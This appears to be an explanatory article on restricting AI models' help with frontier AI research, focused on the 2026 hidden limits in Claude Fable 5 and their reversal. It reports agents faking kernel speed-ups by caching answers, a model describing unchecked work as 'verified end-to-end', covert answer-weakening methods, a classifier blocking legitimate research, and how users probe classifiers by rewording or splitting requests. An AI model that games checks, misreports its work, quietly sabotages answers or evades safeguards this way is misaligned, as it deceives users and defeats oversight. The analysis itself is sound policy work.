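# Restricting AI models' help with frontier AI research as a way to slow the spread of capabilities

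## How models speed up AI research, and what withholding their help is meant to do

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use them to help build the next ones. They also sell access to outsiders, some of whom are building models of their own. An assistance restriction is a rule or technical measure that withholds a model's help with frontier AI research from some users. Its usual purpose is to slow capability proliferation, the spread of an AI capability from the developer that first has it to others. Governments have tried for decades to restrict the spread of other kinds of technical knowledge, but applying the idea to AI models is recent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built such a restriction into a public model in June 2026.

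### How developers build a frontier model

Developers start building a model by gathering text, code and images, mostly from the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material and put the rest into a form a model can learn from. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use, so developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. Post-training needs fewer chips and more people than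 pretraining, though text generated by other models now replaces some of the labour.

Training a frontier model requires a large body of software. The model is too big to fit on one chip, and one chip would need centuries to train it. So engineers write programs that split the model and its data across thousands of chips, synchronize the chips, and restart the work when some of them fail.

AI R&D assistance, the help a model gives in building other models, now extends to all of these stages. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The essay also describes a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude tried one setting after another, traced the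 crash to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic would normally expect that work to take two to three days.

People at the company still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. Automated AI R&D means models doing most or all of the work that human researchers used to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one new model, concluded in June that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers.

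### A concrete task: writing a kernel

A kernel is a small program that tells a GPU how to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) calls writing good kernels critical, but notoriously slow and hard to scale. It is difficult because a GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory, so the engineer has to plan how to cut the tables into tiles, which tiles to keep in the chip's small, fast memory, and how to divide the work among thousands of parallel threads. A bad plan leaves an expensive chip idle. Doubling a kernel's speed lets one chip do the work of two, at least for that operation, which matters a great deal to a company that is short of chips.

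Models were poor at writing fast kernels until recently. *AutoKernel* (2026) cites a 2025 test of 250 kernel problems in which the best models, given one attempt at each, matched the speed of PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, in fewer than 20% of cases.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Intellifusion, a company in Shenzhen, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write three kernels for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A planning agent read a timing profile of the best kernel so far and proposed changes. Several coding agents tried these in parallel, and another agent merged the best results. The system rejected any kernel that gave a wrong answer. The human team set the rules, supplied references and redirected the agents when they got stuck, but neither wrote nor reviewed the code. In the official evaluation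 of a contest at MLSys 2026, one of the kernels ran 1.71 times as fast as the baseline from FlashInfer, an established kernel library. The best entry in the contest's track for humans working with agents reached 1.68 times the baseline speed.

The paper also reports speed-ups of 93 to 1,101 times, but those are relative to plain reference code and are a poor measure of practical gains. The agents also cheated at first, writing some kernels that seemed more than a thousand times faster because they stored the first answer and returned it on every later run.

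*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from Alibaba, where six coding agents were tested on 30 operations from the company's production systems. The best agent reached about 11% of the speed the hardware allows, with each operation weighted by the chip time it uses, and none matched the kernels already in service. The team then built an agent with a better search procedure and a library of 298 reference kernels and 244 documents of optimisation advice. Its kernels beat the hand-tuned ones on both attention operations, which are among the most heavily used. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that agents at Baidu produced better kernels when experts supplied directions than when the agents worked alone.

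Luo and colleagues concluded that limited knowledge of GPU programming can be enough to steer the agents. The Alibaba and Baidu results suggest that more knowledge still leads to better kernels. If so, models most help teams that already know a good deal, including the developers closest to the frontier. These kernels are for running models, but the same method also works on training code. *AutoKernel* cites a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent, working on one GPU, found 20 improvements to a language model's training code in 700 experiments over two days.

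### The argument for withholding help

The case for restriction has five steps:

1. Models speed up AI research.
2. Whoever may use the best model shares in the speed-up.
3. Some of these users have weaker safeguards than the model's developer.
4. Withholding the model's help slows them down.
5. The time gained can go into making AI safer.

The examples above leave little doubt that models speed up research, but the value of a restriction depends on how much they do. SiliconANGLE reported that by August 2026 Anthropic did not think its pace of progress had doubled, but was less confident of this than before. This first step in the argument can be tested against estimates of how much time a restriction could gain.

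The Intellifusion kernels are a clear example of the second step, since an outside company got expert work from a model it had not built. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities, takes this sharing further. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions capable models that researchers made this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation spreads capabilities even from models whose developers keep the parameters secret, but it cannot directly advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. Developers' contract bans, bans on whole countries and efforts against distillation all test how far outsiders can benefit from a model's abilities against its developer's wishes.

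The third step has the least evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) raises only the possibility of speeding up other developers "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Other companies share the general concern. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that six of twelve developers treat AI that accelerates AI research as a threat in its own right. Google DeepMind's policy lists "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models" as a possible result. None of this shows that any particular rival is careless. The country bans and the US export order of June 2026 deserve the most attention here because they restrict access by location or nationality without examining users' safeguards.

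Most of the historical cases are relevant to the fourth step. Export controls on encryption software, export rules in universities and the secrecy around uranium centrifuges show what happens when a state tries to slow others by keeping knowledge from them. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5, first hidden and then visible, raise the question of what happens when a company withholds an AI model's help for the same purpose.

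Anthropic is unsure about the last step, that slower progress is safer. The *Risk Report* says that acceleration leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for society to adapt and regulate. But it also says acceleration might reduce risk, because it could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states and could mean that advanced AI is built with methods similar to today's, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. Proposals for agreements among developers, and for limits on developers' use of their own models, test this step most directly, because their purpose is to use the extra time to make AI safer.

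### Five instruments

The oldest and cheapest way to restrict this help is by contract. Anthropic's terms of service, for example, forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Such a clause doesn't block requests, so the developer has to discover the breach and then close the account or go to court.

Access rules apply earlier, by determining who can use a model. A developer can refuse customers from certain countries, or admit only those it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Such rules depend on the developer knowing who its customers are.

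A classifier is a separate AI system that scans users' requests and flags any in a restricted category, regardless of who sent them. Developers often pair it with a fallback, which passes flagged requests to a less capable model than the one the user chose. Fable 5 now has this arrangement for work such as pretraining pipelines and chip design. The drawback is that the classifier flags some harmless requests by mistake (false positives).

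Hidden weakening gives users the model they chose but makes its answers to restricted work worse without telling them. This appeals to developers because people rarely try to get around a restriction they don't know about. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to limits of this kind in the original system card for Fable 5, and Anthropic dropped them within days. Willison objected to "a model that silently corrupts its replies". A researcher using such a model can't tell whether an experiment failed because of the idea or because of the model.

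A government licence has the force of law and binds both the developer and its customers. In June 2026 the US government used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 because of concerns about cybersecurity, not AI research. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic could comply only by suspending the model for everyone.

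The four instruments that a developer can use on its own all assume that the model runs on computers the developer controls. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it elsewhere. After release, the developer can no longer screen use of the model with a classifier, and a contract or licence is very hard to enforce.

### Slowing rivals or slowing the field

A restriction can slow a developer's rivals while the developer continues at full speed, or it can slow everyone, including the leader. In its system card, Anthropic says it is concerned about the overall pace of AI development, but the Fable 5 safeguard applies to customers, while Anthropic's own engineers still use Claude to build models. The Center for AI Safety notes that critics have suggested the company may simply not want its models to help its competitors. From outside, the measure would look much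 the same under either motive.

A proposal on Willison's weblog would reverse the arrangement by barring the laboratory with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier research, while letting everyone else do so. This would slow the frontier but speed proliferation by helping others catch up. Anthropic objects to this kind of slowdown in *When AI builds itself*, arguing that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. That concern is reasonable, but slowing only the rivals gives the leader a longer lead, which it can use either for safety research or to get further ahead.

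### Why know-how is harder to hold back than goods

Unlike a machine, intangible know-how (technical knowledge that people can pass on by speech, text, code or training) can be in many places at once, and whoever passes it on still has it. People can copy it at almost no cost and carry it across a border in their heads. They also publish it. Luo and colleagues put their kernels on a public website, and Yang and colleagues released their optimisation agent as open source, so restricting the models involved later would not take back either. Others can also rediscover know-how, sometimes just from knowing that something is possible. According to the *Risk Report*, one way Anthropic may speed up its rivals is that they can study its models and infer how to improve their own. US law tries to control such transfers through the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology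 or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, though a "fundamental research exclusion" generally exempts research meant for open publication.

A model's help is partly like a service, because the developer can cut it off at any time while the model runs on the developer's servers. But the answers it has already given are know-how that customers keep.

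### Four questions for every case

The first consideration is enforceability, which is whether whoever imposes the restriction can tell when someone breaks it and do anything about it. A classifier has to recognise a request for frontier research even when the user has split it into innocent-looking pieces. Enforcing an export rule may require knowing what two colleagues said in a private conversation.

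Leakage is the share of a restricted capability that still reaches the restricted parties by another route. It can be high even when enforcement is perfect. For example, a classifier might block every forbidden request to one company's model, while the people making those requests get nearly the same help from another company's model.

Restrictions also affect open research. University groups, safety researchers and small companies write kernels and training code too, and their requests can look just like a rival's and be blocked by mistake. Uncertainty about what the rules allow can also lead people to drop projects or never publish them.

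How long a restriction delays a rival depends on the rival's next best option. Suppose a rival needs twelve months to build its next model unaided, eight with help from the best model on the market, and nine with help from an open-weight model. Withholding the best model then delays the rival by one month, rather than the four months it would if the rival had no alternative.

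## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, keeping Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. It published a 319-page system card with the release, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and risks. In section 1.5, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with some kinds of AI research, and that users would get no notice when this happened.

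*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original version of that section, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The limits applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Anthropic gave three examples: pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for spreading training over many chips, and the design of machine-learning chips (accelerators). It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

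The share of requests affected could have been much higher at the organisations concerned than across all customers. If the affected 0.03% of traffic all came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, 30% of their requests would have got weakened answers (0.03 divided by 0.1). An AI company probably sends far more requests than the average customer, which would lower the share. At ten times the average, it would be 3%.

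Anthropic's launch announcement did not mention the limits on AI development work. According to the passages quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, the announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic promised to inform users whenever one of these classifiers diverted a request.

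### Three ways to weaken a model's answers

Anthropic named three methods for limiting the model: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It did not explain how it would use them, but all three are standard techniques. Each can be applied to only some requests, so Anthropic also needed a way to identify the requests for which it would weaken the model's answers.

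Prompt modification is the simplest method. Developers usually add their own instructions to the user's message, and software can add to or rewrite this combined text before the model receives it. If someone asks how to divide a training run among thousands of chips, for example, the software might remove a detail that a good answer depends on, or add an instruction to stick to textbook material. This method takes few resources, but the model may reveal the added instruction by repeating it in its answer.

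A steering vector acts inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent the text in a form that later layers can use. Some directions in this space of numbers correspond to traits of the output, such as its tone. To find one, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of examples, say careful and careless answers. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector, *v*. While the model is writing an answer, software replaces the activations *h* at a chosen layer with

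*h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength of the push. If α is too large, the output turns to nonsense, so a developer who wants nobody to notice has to push fairly gently.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a model further by adjusting a small number of parameters, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. In the best-known form, low-rank adaptation, a large table of parameters *W* stays fixed while training adjusts two thin tables, *B* and *A*. The model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million parameters. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 160,000, or 0.16% as many. A developer could train such an add-on with mediocre answers to questions about training infrastructure and load it only for requests on that subject, with no added instruction that could appear in the model's answers.

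Whichever method Anthropic used, the user would still have received an answer from Fable 5, possibly a good one. Under Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity safeguards, by contrast, the Claude apps send a flagged request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Programmers who use the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason by default.

Anthropic also reported how the visible fallback affects Fable 5's ability to build software exploits. Its safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts in a test, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 is about as good as Opus 4.8 at such work. For AI development, the original passage included an estimate of how many requests the limits would affect, but not of how much worse the answers would be.

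Some news reports confused the hidden limits with a switch to another model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model when someone used it to build AI. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described quiet rerouting to a lesser model. But the original card stated that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." A secret switch to Opus 4.8 would also have been deceptive, but the user would at least have had full use of a model whose abilities are well documented.

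### Anthropic's reasons for the restriction

Anthropic based the measure on a worry in its February 2026 Risk Report that it could speed up less careful developers. It listed as possible causes distillation and study of its models, leaks of intellectual property, and its own commercial success, which might attract investment to the whole field and increase the supply of chips.

The February report's list of routes does not include a rival asking Claude to write its training code. The June card filled that gap by citing recent models' ability to accelerate their own development, which is a reasonable update given how much the models had improved since February. Still, the February report offers almost no analysis of the route that the restriction was meant to close. Releasing Fable 5 at all may have widened some of the other routes, since a better public model gives rivals more to study and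 investors more reason to spend.

The limits also did not match the worry behind them, which was about developers with poor safeguards. Anthropic described the limits in terms of what a request was about, so a careful laboratory and a reckless one asking the same question would presumably have got the same weakened answer.

Anthropic's other stated reason was enforcement. The ban on competing models in its terms of service mainly restrains people who respect it, which gives an advantage to the developers most willing to break it. A technical limit applies to both groups. This is a good argument for some technical measure, though people who ignore contracts are also the most likely to look for a way around it.

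After the backlash, an Anthropic spokesperson gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a further reason for the safeguards. The spokesperson said that the United States and its allies have an edge in frontier chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that the safeguards were meant to stop adversaries from using Claude to erode that edge, for instance by optimising their own chips. This fits the inclusion of accelerator design fairly well. But it differs from the aim in the card, because it would apply even to an adversary with excellent safety practices. It also does little to explain why the limits should apply to American companies and universities.

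### Does the missing twofold speed-up matter?

A finding in the same system card seems to undercut the restriction. Under Anthropic's safety policy, automated AI research becomes a serious risk if models could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation is dramatically accelerating AI progress. To judge the second, the company looks for a sustained doubling of its pace that it can attribute to AI.

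Anthropic found neither. On its index of general capability, Mythos 5 scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April. Both scores are above the earlier trend by similar amounts. If AI had been speeding up AI research in a compounding way, the newer model would be expected to be further above the trend. The company's internal measures, most of them unpublished, also showed much less than a doubling.

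One reason to withhold help that doesn't yet double anyone's pace is that smaller speed-ups matter too. A developer who works 1.3 times as fast finishes a twelve-month project in a little over nine months. Anthropic also reported that the gains were concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement, and the restricted tasks are largely engineering.

In one of its tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 achieved an average speed-up of 69.6 times, against 32.6 times for Opus 4.8. Part of this gap arose because Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further optimisation. The older Opus 4.7 achieved 50.7 times. A rival without Fable 5 would therefore have lost some of the benefit on this kind of task, but probably less than half.

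Another answer is that a threshold of this kind is hard to detect in advance. Nobody can confirm that a doubling is sustained until it has gone on for a while, and the available tests are weak. METR tested Mythos 5 before its release and thought it probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but METR's test tasks were not hard enough to establish the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was seeing signs that its models were getting better at automated research faster than before.

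Acting before the threshold was therefore defensible, because if Anthropic had waited for proof of a doubling, its rivals would already have had the model's help. But the finding weakens the case for hurrying, which was a large part of Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limits. On the company's own assessment, releasing Fable 5 without this safeguard for a few weeks, while it built a visible version, would probably have done little harm.

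### What Anthropic hoped to gain by hiding the limits

Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the limits until it abandoned the secrecy. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company argued that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

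A user who is told that the classifier has flagged their request for help with a pretraining pipeline can reword it, drop a suspicious term or split it in two, and try again until the notice disappears. A program can do this thousands of times, and each notice reveals a little about where the boundary lies. To withstand this, the developer has to flag a wide band of requests around the forbidden ones, including many harmless ones. Without a notice, the user can judge only by the quality of the answer, which is a slow and noisy signal, so the developer can limit flagging to the core cases.

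When Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned that users might see more false positives (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In the revised card, Anthropic acknowledged that it had prioritized its classifiers' robustness and coverage over their precision.

Even so, the hidden version would probably have worked worse against a determined rival than this suggests. Anthropic had announced it, so any serious competitor knew to be suspicious and could have compared Fable 5's results with those of other models on the same problem. This is easy for GPU kernels, because the agent systems that engineers use to write them already time every attempt and discard the slow ones. A weakened model would have wasted some of the competitor's computing budget without misleading it for long. Bad advice about the design of a large training run is harder to detect,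 because a team may need weeks and a lot of money to discover that it was bad. A rival that had never seen Fable 5 at full strength might not have known how much better its help could be.

Anthropic did not use the same method for biology and cybersecurity, where it considers misuse more directly dangerous, even though hidden safeguards may be much harder to probe. One possible reason is that weakened instructions for a pathogen could still be dangerous, so the developer wants to block the answer altogether. A restriction on AI research only has to slow people down, and mediocre answers are enough to do that.

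### What secrecy cost

The secrecy did the most harm to people whom the limits affected by mistake. A researcher who sees a wrongful refusal can complain, post a screenshot or switch to another model, but a researcher affected by a hidden limit does not know that anything has happened. The secrecy also hurt Anthropic, because complaints are one way to find a classifier's mistakes. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives may have been true, but users could not check it.

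Hidden limits also make researchers doubt answers that have not been weakened. Lambert, who builds models, wrote that he could not trust Fable 5 in his field, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Many researchers were very unlikely to get a weakened answer, but they could not tell whether they were in the affected group because the line between frontier development and ordinary machine-learning research is blurred.

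Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5 gives poor answers to 20% of hard technical questions when it is working normally and 60% when Anthropic has weakened it. For a customer facing the average interference rate of 0.03%, the chance that Anthropic caused a given poor answer is about one in 1,100. For someone at an organisation where 30% of requests get the weakened version, the chance is 56%. Both users see the same thing on their screens, and neither knows which group they are in.

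The model makes ordinary errors often enough that confusing them with deliberate limits is a serious problem. Anthropic used Claude to look for failures in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model by its own staff. In 41, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it was not. In one case it described a revenue-reporting workflow as "verified end-to-end", but the workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. An outside researcher who saw this behaviour while debugging training code could reasonably have wondered whether it was deliberate. The researcher might also have abandoned a sound idea because the code that tested it was bad, and lifting the restriction later would not undo that loss.

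In Anthropic's defence, every developer shapes its models in ways that users never see. Training determines which subjects a model avoids and how hard it works, and users get no notice when this affects an answer. But here Anthropic had a better answer available and deliberately gave a worse one, while letting the user believe that the model was doing its best. Anthropic did publish the policy, so it concealed only the individual interventions. That did not solve the problem, because everyone in the field then knew that their answers might be weakened but had no way to find out whether they had been.

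That uncertainty may have been useful to Anthropic. The card considers the risk that a Claude model with bad goals could undermine research at another AI company. Anthropic lists its safeguards on frontier development as one factor that reduces this risk, because they give other developers less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. Distrust would have had the same effect, but it would also have driven away academics and safety researchers. A model that quietly does poor work for a rival laboratory is also very close to what this part of the card warns about. When Anthropic dropped the hidden version of the safeguards, it also deleted a footnote in this part of the card about the alignment of models running under that version.

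### Welfare concerns about the first version

In the revised card's section on model welfare, Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards led to "apparent distress" in deployed instances of Mythos 5. The prototypes had caused repeated failures of reasoning, which the company compared to "answer thrashing", its name for when a model's reasoning keeps flipping between answers. Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that its models have experiences that matter morally, and it studies their outputs and internal activations for signs of distress.

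Engineers then tracked apparent distress through outward signs and through probes, which look for particular patterns in a model's activations. The version of the safeguards that Anthropic launched caused no increase in apparent distress compared with running the model without them. The section gives no figures, so it is hard to say how large the original effect was or how sensitive the measurements were.

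The prototypes show that weakening a model while it runs, in order to make it less useful on one subject, can disrupt its reasoning in general. This matters whether or not models can suffer. Failures this conspicuous would probably also have alerted users.

Anthropic also considered whether the safeguards went against the model's preferences. It gave Claude models internal documents about the plan and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised various objections, and Anthropic believes it had resolved the central ones by launch. In later interviews, Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback to the hidden one but still expressed some concerns. Such interviews are weak evidence because a model's statements about itself may not reflect its internal states. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of those states.

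### The apology and the reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release, some of it from people usually sympathetic to Anthropic's safety concerns. Goldman quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" whenever research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease involved building AI. Judging by the card's examples, the limits probably did not affect most such research, but scientists could not confirm this.

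Other critics objected to the restriction itself, hidden or not. Will Brown of the open-source startup Prime Intellect took its message to be "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was leaving itself free to use its best model for the same work.

Quiroz-Gutierrez dates the reversal to Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release. Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic had argued that robust visible safeguards take time, but it promised to introduce one within the week, though this would produce more false positives. It issued a corrected system card on 11 June.

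The change only partly satisfied the critics. Lambert praised its speed but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely, which Anthropic did not do. On 12 June, a US government order on foreign access to the model superseded the dispute. The hidden limits had lasted a few days at most, too short a time to show whether they could have slowed a rival.

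## The visible classifier since June 2026, and what it means for researchers

Anthropic still limits help with AI development work, but it no longer hides the limits. A classifier now flags requests that could help someone build a frontier model, and Anthropic discloses each flag, so researchers can see when the restriction affects them. Anthropic has published a fair amount about how this works but very little about how often the classifier is wrong.

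### What happens to a flagged request

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results and memory from earlier conversations. A graduate student who asks Fable 5.1 (the September 2026 successor to Fable 5) for help with a training run in the Claude app could therefore trigger the classifiers with an attached script, even after typing only "fix this bug".

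The app then runs the request again on an Opus model. The student sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the student switches back. The old request is still in the conversation after the switch, so it may trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the message before retrying, but a rival trying to get past the classifier would do the same. Users who don't want an answer from Opus can turn off automatic switching, and the conversation then pauses instead.

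Programs that use the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal instead. According to *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for programmers, the refusal arrives as a successful response with the category label "frontier_llm". The API tries another model only if the programmer has set this up in advance. Software that checks only for errors will miss the refusal, so an agent running experiments overnight could stall without anyone noticing. A company that sells a research assistant built on Fable 5.1 decides whether to tell its customers that Opus wrote an answer, so they may not know either.

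In June, according to longform.social, Anthropic did not charge customers for refusals that came before the model had written anything. It now charges for them when the request involves AI development, biology or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, but not when it involves cybersecurity. Anthropic says it charges because this disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

Charging for refused requests is probably a weak deterrent. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens (word fragments), according to Anthropic's product page for its successor, *Claude Fable 5.2*. At that price, a rival could try 10,000 variations of a 1,000-token request for about $100, although rate limits would slow this down. An honest user whose agent has just read 200,000 tokens of code would pay $2 for one refusal, then pay again for the answer from Opus.

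### Which models and tasks the restriction covers

Anthropic kept its three original examples of restricted work in the revised June system card. By October, the help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 described "a narrow set" of tasks. Anthropic had dropped pretraining pipelines from the examples and added kernels for "certain non-standard chips". These are only examples, so the change doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 will help with a pretraining pipeline.

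According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has no classifier for AI development. The newer Opus 5.5 has one, and requests it flags go to Opus 5.

| Model | Anthropic's examples of restricted work | Model that answers flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, chip design | Opus 4.8 |
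| Fable 5 and 5.1, October 2026 | Distributed training infrastructure, chip design, kernels for certain non-standard chips | An Opus model; the help page does not specify which |
| Opus 5 | No restriction of this kind | Not applicable |
| Opus 5.5 | Kernels for certain machine-learning chips | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | Unclear | Unclear |

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 is cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. So in October the classifier could still restrict Fable 5's help, while Opus 5, often the better model, helped without restriction. Anthropic had released Opus 5 by the start of September, less than three months after it began withholding Fable 5's help. The tasks Opus 5 does better may not include designing chips, so the comparison is rough. But the classifier seems to protect whatever lead the newest models have over the previous ones, rather than keep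 any fixed level of ability from rivals.

It is unclear whether Anthropic kept the classifier for AI development in Fable 5.2. The product page mentions safeguards for cybersecurity and biology only, but Fable 5.1's system card introduced that model in much the same terms, and Fable 5.1 does have the classifier. The API guide's list of models with classifiers leaves out Fable 5.2, but this is probably because Anthropic had not yet updated the list.

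Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for machine-learning research, including running ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what that part contributes) and improving a system's scores step by step. If Fable 5.2 has the classifier, Anthropic can't be using the classifier to target AI research in general.

### Why chips?

Anthropic does not define a "non-standard" chip. Most AI developers outside China train on Nvidia's GPUs or on chips from large cloud companies such as Google, so the phrase presumably refers to less common chips. The obvious candidates are Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend series. The company's spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez in June that the safeguards were meant partly to stop adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips. The October wording fits that aim better than the system card's concern about careless developers.

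There are also practical reasons to focus on these chips. Programmers have spent years writing fast kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, and many of those kernels are public. Newer chips have far fewer, which is a major reason developers hesitate to use them. A model that writes good kernels for such a chip reduces that disadvantage, so refusing this help may slow a rival more than refusing help with GPU kernels would. Such requests are probably also easier to recognise, because engineers often write kernels for Ascend chips in Ascend C, a language a classifier could identify from a few lines.

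Still, a rule about unusual chips is a poor way to find developers with weak safeguards. It could catch an American start-up with a new chip or a university group building experimental hardware, but it would miss a reckless American company that trains on Nvidia's GPUs, unless the company also asked about distributed training. It also probably would not have stopped the team at Intellifusion in Shenzhen, which used Claude to write kernels for mainstream GPUs.

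Anthropic has also described the restriction in commercial terms. Its API guide defines the category as requests that could help develop "competing AI models", which its contracts restrict. A heading in the revised system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". Safety, national security and competition may all have played a part, and a restriction on kernels for unusual chips is consistent with each.

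Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought that under the restriction Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible" to speed up their own work with Anthropic's latest model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). That may be true of that model, but Chan made the prediction in June, before Anthropic released Opus 5 without the classifier. A developer with access to Opus 5 loses only the difference in capability between the two models.

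### The same code serves very different projects

A university group training a modest language model on 64 GPUs and a company training a frontier model on 50,000 both need software to spread the work across their chips. The company's job is much harder because at that scale some chip is nearly always failing, but much of the code is similar. Both teams may start from the same public library, and the number of chips can be set by a single line in a settings file.

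That number is one of the best signs of frontier work, but the classifier often doesn't have access to it. The classifier reads the request and any attached files, but it can't inspect the user's computers. A rival who knows this can leave the number out. The student, who has no reason to think about it, may attach a script copied from a large company's public code and look more like a frontier developer than the rival.

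Safety researchers may also make requests that match, almost word for word, those from a company building a competing model. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, sometimes train small models from scratch and alter the training code to record what happens at every step. People who study reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by cheating, need to run the kind of reinforcement learning frontier developers use. Evaluators who test large open-weight models have to run them efficiently on many chips.

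Knowing a project's purpose would be of limited help. A university group that finds a way to train models twice as fast will normally publish it, and a frontier developer can then use it. Blocking that group's request isn't clearly a mistake if the aim is to slow frontier development, even if the group's intentions are harmless, but it clearly is a mistake if the aim is to avoid helping developers with poor safeguards. Part of the difficulty is therefore that Anthropic's account of its aim has shifted, which a more accurate classifier wouldn't fix.

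### How often the classifier is wrong

The restriction on AI development accounts for a small part of all fallbacks. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to the launch announcement quoted by Interconnects. The hidden limits on AI development affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, in addition to these fallbacks.

A higher figure of 0.05% has also circulated but is doubtful. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) attributes it to Anthropic and gives Fortune as the article's source, but Fortune (2026) reported 0.03%. Noqta also applied the 0.05% to the hidden version, so even if the figure is right, it wouldn't be evidence that the visible classifier flags more requests. The visible classifier probably does flag more, since Anthropic warned of more false positives after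 the change, but the revised system card contains no new estimate.

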